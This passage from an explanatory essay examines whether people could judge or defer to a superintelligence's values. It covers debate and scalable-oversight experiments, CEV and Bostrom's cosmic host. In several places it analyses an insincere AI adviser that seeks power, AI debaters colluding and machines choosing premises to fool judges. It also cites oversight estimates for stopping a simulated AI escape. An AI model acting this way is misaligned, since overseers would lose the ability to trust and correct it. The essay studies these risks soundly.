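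Petersen then argues that a coherent mind has to treat its future self as a partner. He borrows an example from Sharon Street, a character called Hortense who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. A mind that planned well would avoid this kind of conflict with its future self.

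A machine that can copy itself has no sharp line between its future self and its descendants, so it would have to cooperate with both. Petersen extends this argument back to the machine's designers. The machine would see that they had aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, and it would work out why they wanted paperclips. It would then find no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's. Petersen thinks that a mind that formed its own goals by trying to fit everybody's together would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

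The backward step looks like the weakest. A woman may know that her parents raised her to take over the family law firm, understand why they wanted it, and still become a sculptor. She has misunderstood nothing, and her aims need not conflict. A machine could also learn all about its designers' purposes without adopting them as its own. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to a similar argument, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen relies on the machine's beliefs about selves and successors to rule this out, but a coherent Caligula could hold those beliefs too.

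Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He says that each claim in the argument is plausible but that the claims are much less plausible together. For example, six independent claims that were each 82% likely would have about a 30% chance of all being true. His estimate covers only machines that would become ethical without anyone's help, so someone who expected designers to help somewhat would start with a higher estimate.

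Petersen and Bostrom can both be right, because the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while Petersen's argument is about which are likely. A paperclip machine could be possible but rare. Deutsch expects it to be rare because he thinks forcing a mind's creativity into a single channel makes the mind worse at dealing with surprises.

Petersen makes one large exception. If programmers could describe a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the size, the machine would have no goal to learn and no need to reason about it. He says we would still be in serious trouble then. But people would also find this machine's values the easiest to judge, if they could find out what those values were. A simple goal is easy to understand, and anybody can see that covering the Earth in paperclips would be bad. People would need Petersen to be right mainly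 about machines with complicated goals, which they would struggle to judge for themselves.

### Checking an answer that nobody could have found

Perhaps people could check a superintelligence's conclusions without being able to reach them, since many problems are easier to check than to solve. For example, somebody who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but anyone given the answer can confirm it by multiplying 83 by 97.

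Long proofs are the best case. Suppose a machine produces a proof of 100,000 lines, in which each line has to follow from earlier ones by a stated rule. A clerk who knows the rules can check any line without knowing what the proof is about, and a thousand clerks could check the whole proof between them even if none of them understood it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI models. A person accepts a model's answer only because it has passed certain checks, each of which has a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one in two and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty of them.

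Suppose the machine argues that people should painlessly kill most wild animals. Its first premise is that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. Its second is that it is right to end, painlessly, any life that contains more suffering than happiness. The conclusion follows from these premises, as a logician could quickly confirm. Biologists could make some progress on the first premise, but there is no mechanical procedure for checking the second. People could test it on other cases, and would soon find that it also permits killing an unhappy hermit in his sleep. Deciding whether to give up the premise or accept the killing would take the same kind of judgement they had hoped to replace with checking.

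The machine could also pick premises to suit its judges. Suppose people accept only 1% of false moral premises. A machine that could predict their reactions and privately went through 500 false premises would find, on average, five that they would accept, and it would need only one. The twenty checks are safe against this because their limit holds for whichever false claim the machine chooses, but nobody knows of a similar limit for moral intuitions.

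People who checked the argument would still catch a contradiction or an invented fact, and would then have good reason to reject it. But finding no faults wouldn't show that its premises are true.

### A ladder of philosophers

But people do judge philosophy above their own level. Most philosophy students can tell that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher, though hardly any of them could have written his books. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post published by the research organisation Forethought in 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog bases a plan on this ability.

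Human philosophers would design tests and use them to grade AI systems. Developers would improve the systems until they were somewhat better at philosophy than most of the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it. At each stage, the graders would judge the reasoning regardless of whether they agreed with the conclusion, unless the conclusion was so absurd that it must have come from a mistake. Developers could also run several of these sequences at once and put more trust in answers that several sequences produced.

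Computer scientists study similar schemes under the name "scalable oversight", in which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback that helps train more powerful models.

When each generation chooses its successor, one bad choice can make the whole chain fail. If each generation has a 90% chance of choosing a successor that really is better, and no later generation corrects a mistake, ten choices in a row succeed only about 35% of the time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities in the same way for chains of AI overseers. They estimate that oversight by debate would work 51.7% of the time across a large gap in ability, compared with 50% for guessing.

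Small biases could grow as well. For example, the first philosophers might be a little too fond of elegant writing, so that elegance makes up 10% of the grade when it should count for nothing. They would then pick systems that write elegantly, and these might like elegance more than the philosophers did. If elegance's share of the grade is multiplied by 1.3 with each generation, it will be more than half after seven generations. Running several ladders wouldn't reveal the bias if the same philosophers had started them all, because the ladders would all drift the same way and their agreement would look like success.

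The ladder is more reliable if later generations can find the mistakes they inherit. If the 90% figure stays the same but each generation also has a 30% chance of noticing and correcting an inherited mistake, the chance that the ladder is on course settles at about 75%, however many steps it has. A later generation could find an old mistake in biology by running an experiment, but to find one in moral philosophy it might have only the intuitions that the mistaken generation passed on to it.

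Bentham's Bulldog admits several ways the plan could fail. Careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that began with the wrong intuitions would still end up wrong. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never agree. Above some level, graders might also be unable to recognise work better than their own. In response to the worry about the Kantian and the utilitarian, Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans already seem to know some philosophical truths that nobody can verify, so philosophical skill presumably does more than keep beliefs consistent. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at "maybe 60%".

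The plan it calls arguably the most promising comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then trust those on moral questions. This would give people a firmer basis for trust than their own philosophical taste. But a way of reasoning that works for forecasts and mathematics might not work for moral questions like the hermit case, and nobody could check whether it did.

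Even if the ladder worked, it would produce a machine that was good at moral philosophy but might not have good values. People could ask it to judge the superintelligence for them, but Davidson describes a difficulty with chains like this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and a Saturnian tells us he can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We have only his word that he is translating, and we would soon wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian. Similarly, people could check the first generation of AI philosophers and perhaps some of the second, but if the tenth told them that the superintelligence's values were good, they would have to decide whether to believe it without being able to check.

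## The view that humans should defer instead of judging

People often believe things they can't check. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis is practising epistemic deference, which means adopting someone else's judgement because it is more likely than your own to be right. If a superintelligence were more likely than people to be right about good and bad, perhaps they should defer to it in the same way and stop trying to judge its values for themselves.

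### From better moral thinking to deference

In 2003 Bostrom claimed that a superintelligence would answer moral questions better than people, so far as reasoning and evidence can answer them, and concluded that people could leave many of those questions to it. If they didn't know how to evaluate an outcome, they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have evaluated it if they had been more intelligent, had better memories, and thought about it for a very long time. They could also ask it what they had meant by a badly worded request.

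He thought the designers still had to be careful, because they would have to choose the machine's top goal before it could advise anybody. He argued that a machine that started out friendly would stay friendly, just as a friend who cares about you wants to go on caring and would refuse a pill that made him want to hurt you. But the paperclip machine would also resist being made kind, so a bad start could be permanent.

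Bostrom turned the idea into a principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in the chapter on what goals to give such a machine. According to the EA Forum entry on the principle, humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs. The entry calls this a heuristic, a rule of thumb that may have exceptions.

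*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) lists reasons to expect human moral thinking to be worse than a superintelligence's. People answer the same dilemma differently when its wording changes. They do things they have already decided are wrong. They reflect on their commitments only occasionally, and often can't tell what led them to a judgement. They may also assume that morality consists only of rights, duties and utility.

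A machine without these faults might well make fewer moral mistakes. But part of the conclusion comes from the definition of superintelligence. *Meta-ethics and AI* defines it as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of the tasks humans can do. If moral reasoning is one of those tasks, the machine is better at it by definition. People would still have to find out whether an actual machine fitted the definition.

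### How much weight to give a better judge

A person who defers could set her own reasons aside, or she could add the other judge's verdict to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses "AI preemptionism" for the view that a reliable AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Its supporters appeal to track records. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly, an AI system reads 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 scans they will disagree about 23, and the system will be right about 19 of those. If she always follows the system, she gets 95 right. If she backs herself in one disagreement out of five because she feels sure, but her confidence is unrelated to whether she is right, she gets 92 right.

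Lange prefers to treat the AI's verdict as a strong reason to weigh with her own. If the radiologist weighs the two correctly, she will still follow the system in all 23 disagreements, but she will be 83% confident in its verdict instead of 95%, and she might order another scan. She will also get more than 95% of cases right if she sometimes knows something the system doesn't, such as that an old injury left a shadow on the patient's lung.

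Lange argues that people should defer to the AI by default, with four exceptions: when the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated mistakes, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the person has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider. He worries that people will forget the last exception. Users may assume that an AI has already considered their reasons if it usually does well and never hesitates or shows its reasoning.

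Lange writes mainly about fields like medicine and finance, and his conditions apply differently to a superintelligence giving moral advice. It would probably have considered any reason a person could think of, so people would rarely have anything to add. But nobody has shown that any machine is reliable about ethics in the way that tests can show a system reads scans reliably. If that puts moral questions outside the machine's proven area, people should not defer to it on any of them, however clever it is.

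*Phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the skill of seeing what to do in a particular situation, and some philosophers fear that people who rely on AI will lose it. In *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, Tsai and Ku (2024) propose as a compromise that people should use their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligence's output whenever possible. Someone could do this by working through a problem herself and then adopting the machine's answer anyway. This would keep her in practice and give her a better chance of noticing if the machine's answers started to go wrong.

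### An adviser who might not be sincere

Unlike a radiologist using a scanner, people who defer to a superintelligence have to consider whether it wants something. Suppose it asserts that the world would go better if it ran the courts. Before hearing this, people gave the claim a probability of 0.2. A sincere adviser is right 99% of the time. An insincere one wants to run the courts, so it makes the assertion whether or not it is true.

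If people are certain that the adviser is sincere, its assertion should raise their confidence in the claim from 0.2 to about 0.96. If they think there is a 0.9 chance that it is sincere, their confidence should rise only to about 0.69, and if they think the chance is 0.5, only to about 0.33.

Let s be the chance that the adviser is sincere. It asserts a true claim with probability 0.99s + (1 − s), and a false one with probability 0.01s + (1 − s). The first expression divided by the second is the factor by which its assertion multiplies the odds that the claim is true, which start at one to four. If s is 0.9, that factor is about nine.

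Making the adviser more accurate hardly helps. If a sincere adviser were never wrong, and people still thought there was a 90% chance that the adviser was sincere, their confidence in the claim would be 71% instead of 69%. To be 95% confident in the claim, they would need to be about 99.7% sure that the original adviser was sincere. Bostrom's principle is based on the machine's beliefs being more likely to be true than people's, but people would hear only what the machine chose to tell them.

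The adviser's assertion that it ought to run the courts is also evidence about its sincerity. People who were 90% confident that it was sincere should drop to about 65%, because an insincere adviser was certain to say this and a sincere one probably wouldn't have. If it said that humans should keep the courts, they could believe it, since the insincere adviser in this example never says that. Outside this example, an insincere adviser might say it to earn trust for a larger request.

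People would have to do some evaluation of their own before they could safely defer to a superintelligence. They would need good reason to think it was honest with them, but they wouldn't need to know everything it valued or why, just as a patient doesn't need to know her cardiologist's politics.

### Moral experts and other experts

If two superintelligences were both certainly sincere but disagreed about whether people have a duty to create as many happy people as they can, people would have to decide which to believe. They could pick the one whose other moral views seemed wiser, but that would rely on the moral judgement that deference was meant to replace. Or they could pick the one with the better record in science, much as in Shulman's plan, and assume that success there carries over to ethics.

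Bostrom makes a similar assumption when he doubts that humans would detect moral truths better than the cosmic host. General ability is some evidence of moral ability, since many abilities go together, but human experience doesn't suggest a very strong connection. For example, a brilliant chemist can usually judge better than her neighbours whether a water supply is safe, but she isn't obviously better at deciding whether to break a promise to a dying friend.

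To test a machine's moral ability, developers might ask it 1,000 moral questions on which nearly everybody agrees. Suppose it gives the accepted answer to 990 of them, and then says that people should stop having children. Its record shows that it does well on questions people could already answer without it. Nobody could be sure whether the machine was wrong on the other ten questions or the accepted answers were.

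People could defer much more safely about facts that matter to morality. If a vet tells a woman that fish feel pain, and she gives up eating them because she already thinks it wrong to cause needless pain, she has relied on him only for the fact. Philosophers are much more suspicious of what they call pure moral deference, as when she gives up fish just because somebody told her that eating them is wrong. Some object that we can't identify moral experts. Others object that, even if the expert is right, she doesn't understand why eating fish is wrong. She couldn't explain it to her son, for example, or work out whether the rule covers prawns.

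Many human moral mistakes probably come from factual errors or from the biases that *Meta-ethics and AI* describes. A superintelligence could correct many of these without anyone having to take its basic values on trust. It could show people that a policy they supported was impoverishing the people it was meant to help, or that they had judged two similar cases differently because one victim was better looking.

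### What people would want if they knew more

If constructivists are right, a machine could work out what follows from a person's values better than she can. So people might not have to rely on the machine's own values. They could ask it what they would want if they understood more, and have it act on the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is really in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

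He proposed that a superintelligence should estimate what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should act where their extrapolated wishes agree. The machine would use this coherent extrapolated volition only as a starting point. It could then find out what arrangement people would really choose, and they might choose to switch the machine off.

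Fred's boxes are an easy case, because he would agree at once if somebody opened them. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean both how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the answer would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find it "blankly incomprehensible", which is worse than finding it outrageous, because an outraged person knows what he is objecting to.

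Conitzer's Council, which decided that ants would like to travel near the speed of light, was working at a very long distance. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be more careful than that. He supposes that our remote future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. This wouldn't be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would be a good reason to stop anybody destroying the cheesecakes we have. As distance grows, "do this" should lose force much faster than "don't do that". (He later doubted whether the first version of the machine should include this rule.)

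If people's wishes turned out to be too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, the machine should stop and call a programmer rather than guess.

Yudkowsky also considered giving one person a final check. This Last Judge, chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, would look at the future the machine predicted and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure the check would be necessary, but he held that nobody should trust a process until they have seen that it works better than they do. He allowed the programmers to switch the machine off but not to control the result, because if they could adjust it until they liked it, they would be ruling the world themselves. He thought they might fairly try about three versions, but not sixteen.

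The Last Judge would have a difficult job, because even a good future would probably contain something horrifying. Yudkowsky asks what Americans in 1800 would have made of America in 2000. Abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was over, but most would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Suppose that a judge would be horrified by 90% of bad futures and 60% of good ones. If a future had a 50% chance of being bad before she saw it, her horror should raise that chance only to 60%. If she vetoed everything that horrified her, she would reject most of the good futures and still allow 10% of the bad ones.

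A human judge might do better if she judged the reasons as well as the result. Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason". An American in 1800 who was shocked by a mixed marriage might still have followed an argument that black and white people are equals. Judging the reasons would help when the result is moderately far from the judge's own views, but if it were very far from them, she couldn't follow the argument either and would again have to trust the process that produced it.

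Yudkowsky writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it, since it might be mistaken or he might simply disagree with the rest of humanity. He would rather the machine didn't argue with people at all, because they might come to settle every moral question by asking it. If the machine then tried to predict how they would answer after thinking for longer, it would find only that they would ask the machine. So people would have to keep making moral judgements for the machine to have anything to extrapolate.

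His argument for including everybody is about fairness. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared getting it wrong. He would tell them to distrust their present opinions and extrapolate from all of humanity, and they would presumably tell him the same, so he follows that advice himself. He admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might outvote the rest, and he sees no way to rule this out without imposing his own values on everyone.

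Yudkowsky (2023), in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes trying the idea with a very advanced AI only if one is extremely confident of aligning it on complicated goals. The sincerity problem remains, because a machine with its own plans could claim that humanity's extrapolated volition supported them.

### The cosmic host

Yudkowsky starts from what humans want, but in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that insisting on human norms at all costs may be arrogant, because humans may be newcomers in a cosmos that already has its own norms. The manuscript is a draft (version 0.5) in which Bostrom hedges most of his claims, and he says it doesn't cover everything relevant to a final judgement.

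He is more confident that there is a cosmic host. Its members might be civilisations the size of galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or makers who are simulating us. The simulation argument is one reason to expect a host, and cosmology provides others. If space is flat or open, is much the same everywhere, and doesn't loop back on itself, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of physics also predict a vast number of other universes. Humans may also build a superintelligence that later becomes a host.

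Having several routes raises the chance that at least one is right. If four independent routes each had a 40% chance, the chance that some host exists would be about 87%. But the routes lead to very different hosts. Makers who were simulating us could stop the program, while a civilisation in another universe couldn't do anything to us, so a reason to respect one may not be a reason to respect the other.

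Bostrom describes how a host might care about places it can't reach. It might care how people there are doing. Or one member of the host might care how humans behave because a second member predicts human behaviour and treats the first better or worse depending on the prediction. Even a host that could reach us might choose not to intervene. Bostrom compares it to parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject him with a serum that would guarantee it. They might decide not to use it out of respect for him, and still hope that he chooses the farm.

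Norms could form among such beings in two main ways. They might come to want similar things, perhaps because any society with AI advisers and the power to redesign itself ends up with much the same values. Bostrom adds that nearly all the AI systems that escape their builders' control might, for all we know, go wrong in the same direction. Or they might keep their different aims and cooperate anyway. Those in contact could work out rules as human societies do. Those too far apart to talk could each predict what the others would do and choose on that basis, like two friends who lose each other in a city and both go to the main railway station. Even enemies might want a common rule, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

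He then gives three moral grounds for respecting these norms, besides the prudent one that breaking them might cost us something.

The constitutive ground for deferring is that morality partly consists in the host's norms, or in some idealised version of them. If so, asking whether the norms are good would be a little like asking whether the standard metre is really a metre long. Plato raised the classic difficulty for such views in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. If the host approved of torturing children for fun, most people would conclude that the host was wrong. Bostrom could reply that idealised norms would never include that. But someone has to say what counts as idealising, and if we idealise the norms by removing whatever seems monstrous to us, we are relying heavily on human moral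 judgement.

The derivative ground relies on ordinary morality, which already requires us to respect other people's wishes in some situations. The host's norms don't themselves have to be part of morality. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. A guest may have reason to follow house rules that seem odd and misguided. This is probably the most plausible of the three grounds, but it has limits. A guest who should take off her shoes when the host asks still shouldn't help him beat his dog. She also chose to visit, whereas humans didn't choose to live in the cosmos.

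Moral realists might defer to the host on epistemic grounds, because it is more likely than we are to know the moral truth. Bostrom concedes that without a message from the host, our only access to its moral opinions may be through our own moral thinking. He still finds it useful to imagine how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to a creature with a different evolutionary history. This is good advice for improving one's own judgement, but it doesn't replace that judgement. He also suggests keeping options open until we can hear from the host or know nearly as much as it does.

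Bostrom concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the host's norms and cooperates widely. It shouldn't even decide for itself how much say humanity deserves. Even if we think every civilisation should have one vote, the cosmic order might give a vote to every joule of energy. He also thinks the host might want us to build a superintelligence, because it could discover the norms far more reliably than we can. But people would then rely on the machine to tell them what the host wanted. A machine with the goal of running the courts could report that the host wanted it to run them, and people would find this even harder to check than a claim about human wishes.

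### When a rule is a norm

Bostrom's proposal depends on five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations would have to be rational in something like the sense we understand. Some of them would have to be able to coordinate over enormous distances. They would need stable preferences about what happens far away. Some of those preferences would have to bind us morally, or at least give us a prudent reason to comply. A superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about a third.

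The third assumption may be weaker than it looks, because a civilisation could be immensely powerful and have no wishes about humans. It might hide from its neighbours for fear of attack, lose interest in everything outside its own region, or shut down for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Researchers can so far investigate the last assumption only by asking existing AI models about the idea.

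Even if the host exists and wants things from us, its wishes might not be norms. People queue at a bus stop because each expects the others to queue and to object if somebody pushes in. This norm restrains strong passengers as well as weak ones. A rule that holds only because one side can enforce it with almost no effort or risk is domination. If a man with a gun orders everyone to let him on first, they have an excellent reason to obey, but no norm requires them to.

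Members of the host might have real norms among themselves if they are roughly equal in power. Humans are not their equals and could not hold them to a bargain, so the same rules might amount to domination when applied to us, much as an agreement among ranchers about grazing land binds the ranchers but does nothing for the cattle. Our prudential reasons to comply would be as strong as ever, but our moral reasons would be weaker because we would be excluded from the reciprocity that makes it fair to expect people to follow a rule.

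This doesn't show that we should ignore the host, because some of its rules might protect weak creatures, and we would have reason to follow those whoever had made them. The train passengers' wish for fresh air also counts for something, even if they could never enforce it. But in both cases we would comply because of what the rule or wish would do or whom it would help, and we would have to examine it to find that out.

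### Whether a maker's purpose has authority

The host might include beings who made us, perhaps for a purpose. Many people feel that such a purpose would settle how we ought to live, just as a knife's purpose settles what a good knife is.

Thomas Nagel tested this idea in his 1971 essay *The Absurd*. He imagines us learning that other creatures are raising us for food, and even that breeders developed the human race for this purpose. Nagel says this still wouldn't give our lives meaning, because we wouldn't know what significance the creatures' own lives had. And although our role as food might make our lives meaningful to them, it isn't clear how it would make our lives meaningful to us.

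He admits that religious people usually have something better in mind. They expect to share in God's glory, whereas a chicken doesn't share in the glory of coq au vin. But he thinks we could step back from that purpose too and ask what its point was, just as we can with the aims of a single human life.

Robert Nozick used a similar case in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). We wouldn't be satisfied if our cosmic role were to be food for important intergalactic travellers, even if they said afterwards that we tasted good. Serving as a warning to others about how not to behave wouldn't satisfy us either. Nozick thinks a role worth having would have to draw on things about ourselves that we value.

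Both philosophers were writing about meaning, but their examples also count against the view that we owe our makers obedience. If the breeders explained that they had made us to be eaten, hardly anyone would think it wrong to run away. A better purpose might move us more, but probably because it was better. Suppose a couple conceive a daughter so that she can donate bone marrow to her sick brother. When she grows up, she has a strong reason to help him, because he is ill and she can save him. She would have the same reason if her parents had conceived her by accident.

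A daughter may also owe her parents gratitude for bringing her up. Makers who had looked after us could perhaps claim the same kind of gratitude, though people whose children have died might doubt that anyone had looked after them. Gratitude also has limits. A grateful daughter should probably visit her parents, but she needn't marry the man they chose for her, even if they planned the match before she was born.

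## What experiments show about judging a more capable mind

People who hold any of these views have to guess how well humans can tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones when the other side knows more. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have tested people, and weak AI models standing in for people, against models that know more or argue better.

### Being convinced

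AI models already change people's minds more effectively than trained humans do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

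Ordinary members of the public moved people's ratings 4.7 points further than the comparison chat did. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. By the same measure, the debaters moved ratings 8.3 points and the AI models about 14. Later, 43 of the debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their result rose to 9.7 points, which was still below the AI's, and the gain was small enough to be chance.

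The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Across the groups of persuaders, human and machine, the number of factual claims they made, true or false, predicted very closely how much people changed their views. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

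In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the humans' effect.

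The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, so a friend or a doctor speaking face to face might do better against the AI. Because policy proposals have no known correct answers to check against, the experiments also can't show how much more often the AI would convince people of something true than of something false. That comparison determines how much anyone should learn from being convinced.

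Suppose she starts out 50% confident in a claim. An ordinary arguer would convince her half the time if the claim was true and a tenth of the time if it was false. If he convinces her, she should be about 83% confident in it. A brilliant arguer would convince her 95% of the time if the claim was true and 90% of the time if it was false. If that arguer convinces her, she should be only about 51% confident, though she will probably feel much surer than that. If an arguer could convince her of anything, true or false, being convinced should leave her confidence at 50%.

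She could still check the brilliant arguer's claims one by one, and the results would be evidence. But she can't check many when a new claim arrives every few seconds, and the AI in these experiments was most persuasive when it made many claims.

### Two arguers instead of one

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, so that one system might show people how another is misleading them. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the other debater can win by pointing it out. The method relies on answers being easier to check than to find, and it assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

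Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, in at most 150 words a round. In the main test, human judges made 953 judgements.

Judges who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60% of the time. With a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer as often as the right one, they got 78% right, and after a debate they got 88%. Letting them question the debaters made no difference. When judges were at least 75% confident, as they were in about two thirds of cases, they were right 94% of the time.

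The researchers also made the arguers more persuasive, for instance by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another model pick the most convincing. This made an AI judge more accurate when two of these arguers debated, but less accurate when only one advised it. That result is the best reason to hope that debate could counter the kind of persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

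The judges had a lot of help, though. Software marked each quotation that came from the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues admit that without this check, a debater could have made up a story in which its answer was right. The judges' only disadvantage was not having the story, since the researchers had picked questions that every earlier reader with the text and unlimited time had answered correctly.

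In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried debate without a hidden text or a quotation checker. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life). About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to get a question about American policy on them wrong. Participants answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The researchers collected 507 human decisions across five experiments.

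Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate was probably not just luck, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who dropped their first answers and guessed at random would have reached 50%, about half of the gain. Khan's judges did much better, probably partly because of the checked quotations, though the questions, models and judges also differed.

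Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' scores rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve the results.

AI judges gained much less from debate, and some did worse. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate, after instructing some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. If the graders in a ladder of AI philosophers all came from the same model, the majority could therefore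 talk the minority out of a correct answer.

### Judging across a wider gap

As debaters become more capable, a judge might learn more from their debate because they have more to tell, or less because the judge can follow less of it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated what determines which happens. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

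They tested five pairs of strong and weak models. In three of them, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The score rose mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. A single criticism produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

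In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked far less after receiving a critique, summarising the objection as if it were evidence. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

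If they are right, a wider gap would make one condition easier to meet and the other harder. A superintelligent critic would be better than a human judge at spotting a bad plan, but the judge would also have to check the criticism. A critic of a program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through what happens. But if the critic objected to the anteater farms, the ants would have nothing they could check.

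Very weak judges may do better without a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers. The method would be risky with a superintelligence, because two advisers who both wanted to run the courts could easily settle their differences, and the judge would hear no objection. Debate has a similar weakness if the debaters secretly cooperate.

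Engels and colleagues, whose low estimate for chains of overseers came up earlier, also measured how the results of debate change with the ability of the judges and debaters. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges won more often, and they weren't fooled more often when the debaters were more capable. This is encouraging, and it makes sense because a more skilled liar also faced a more skilled opponent.

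Their other tests went much worse than debate. They estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the final system was 400 points above the first overseer on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a player 400 points weaker would expect to score about one point in eleven games. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, a game of finding the liar in a group, 10.0% for spotting a flaw a model had deliberately hidden in a program, and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. All of these rates fell further as the systems became stronger. Debate also depends on a second system willing to argue honestly against the first, and people facing a single superintelligence might not have one.

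### Rating moral advice

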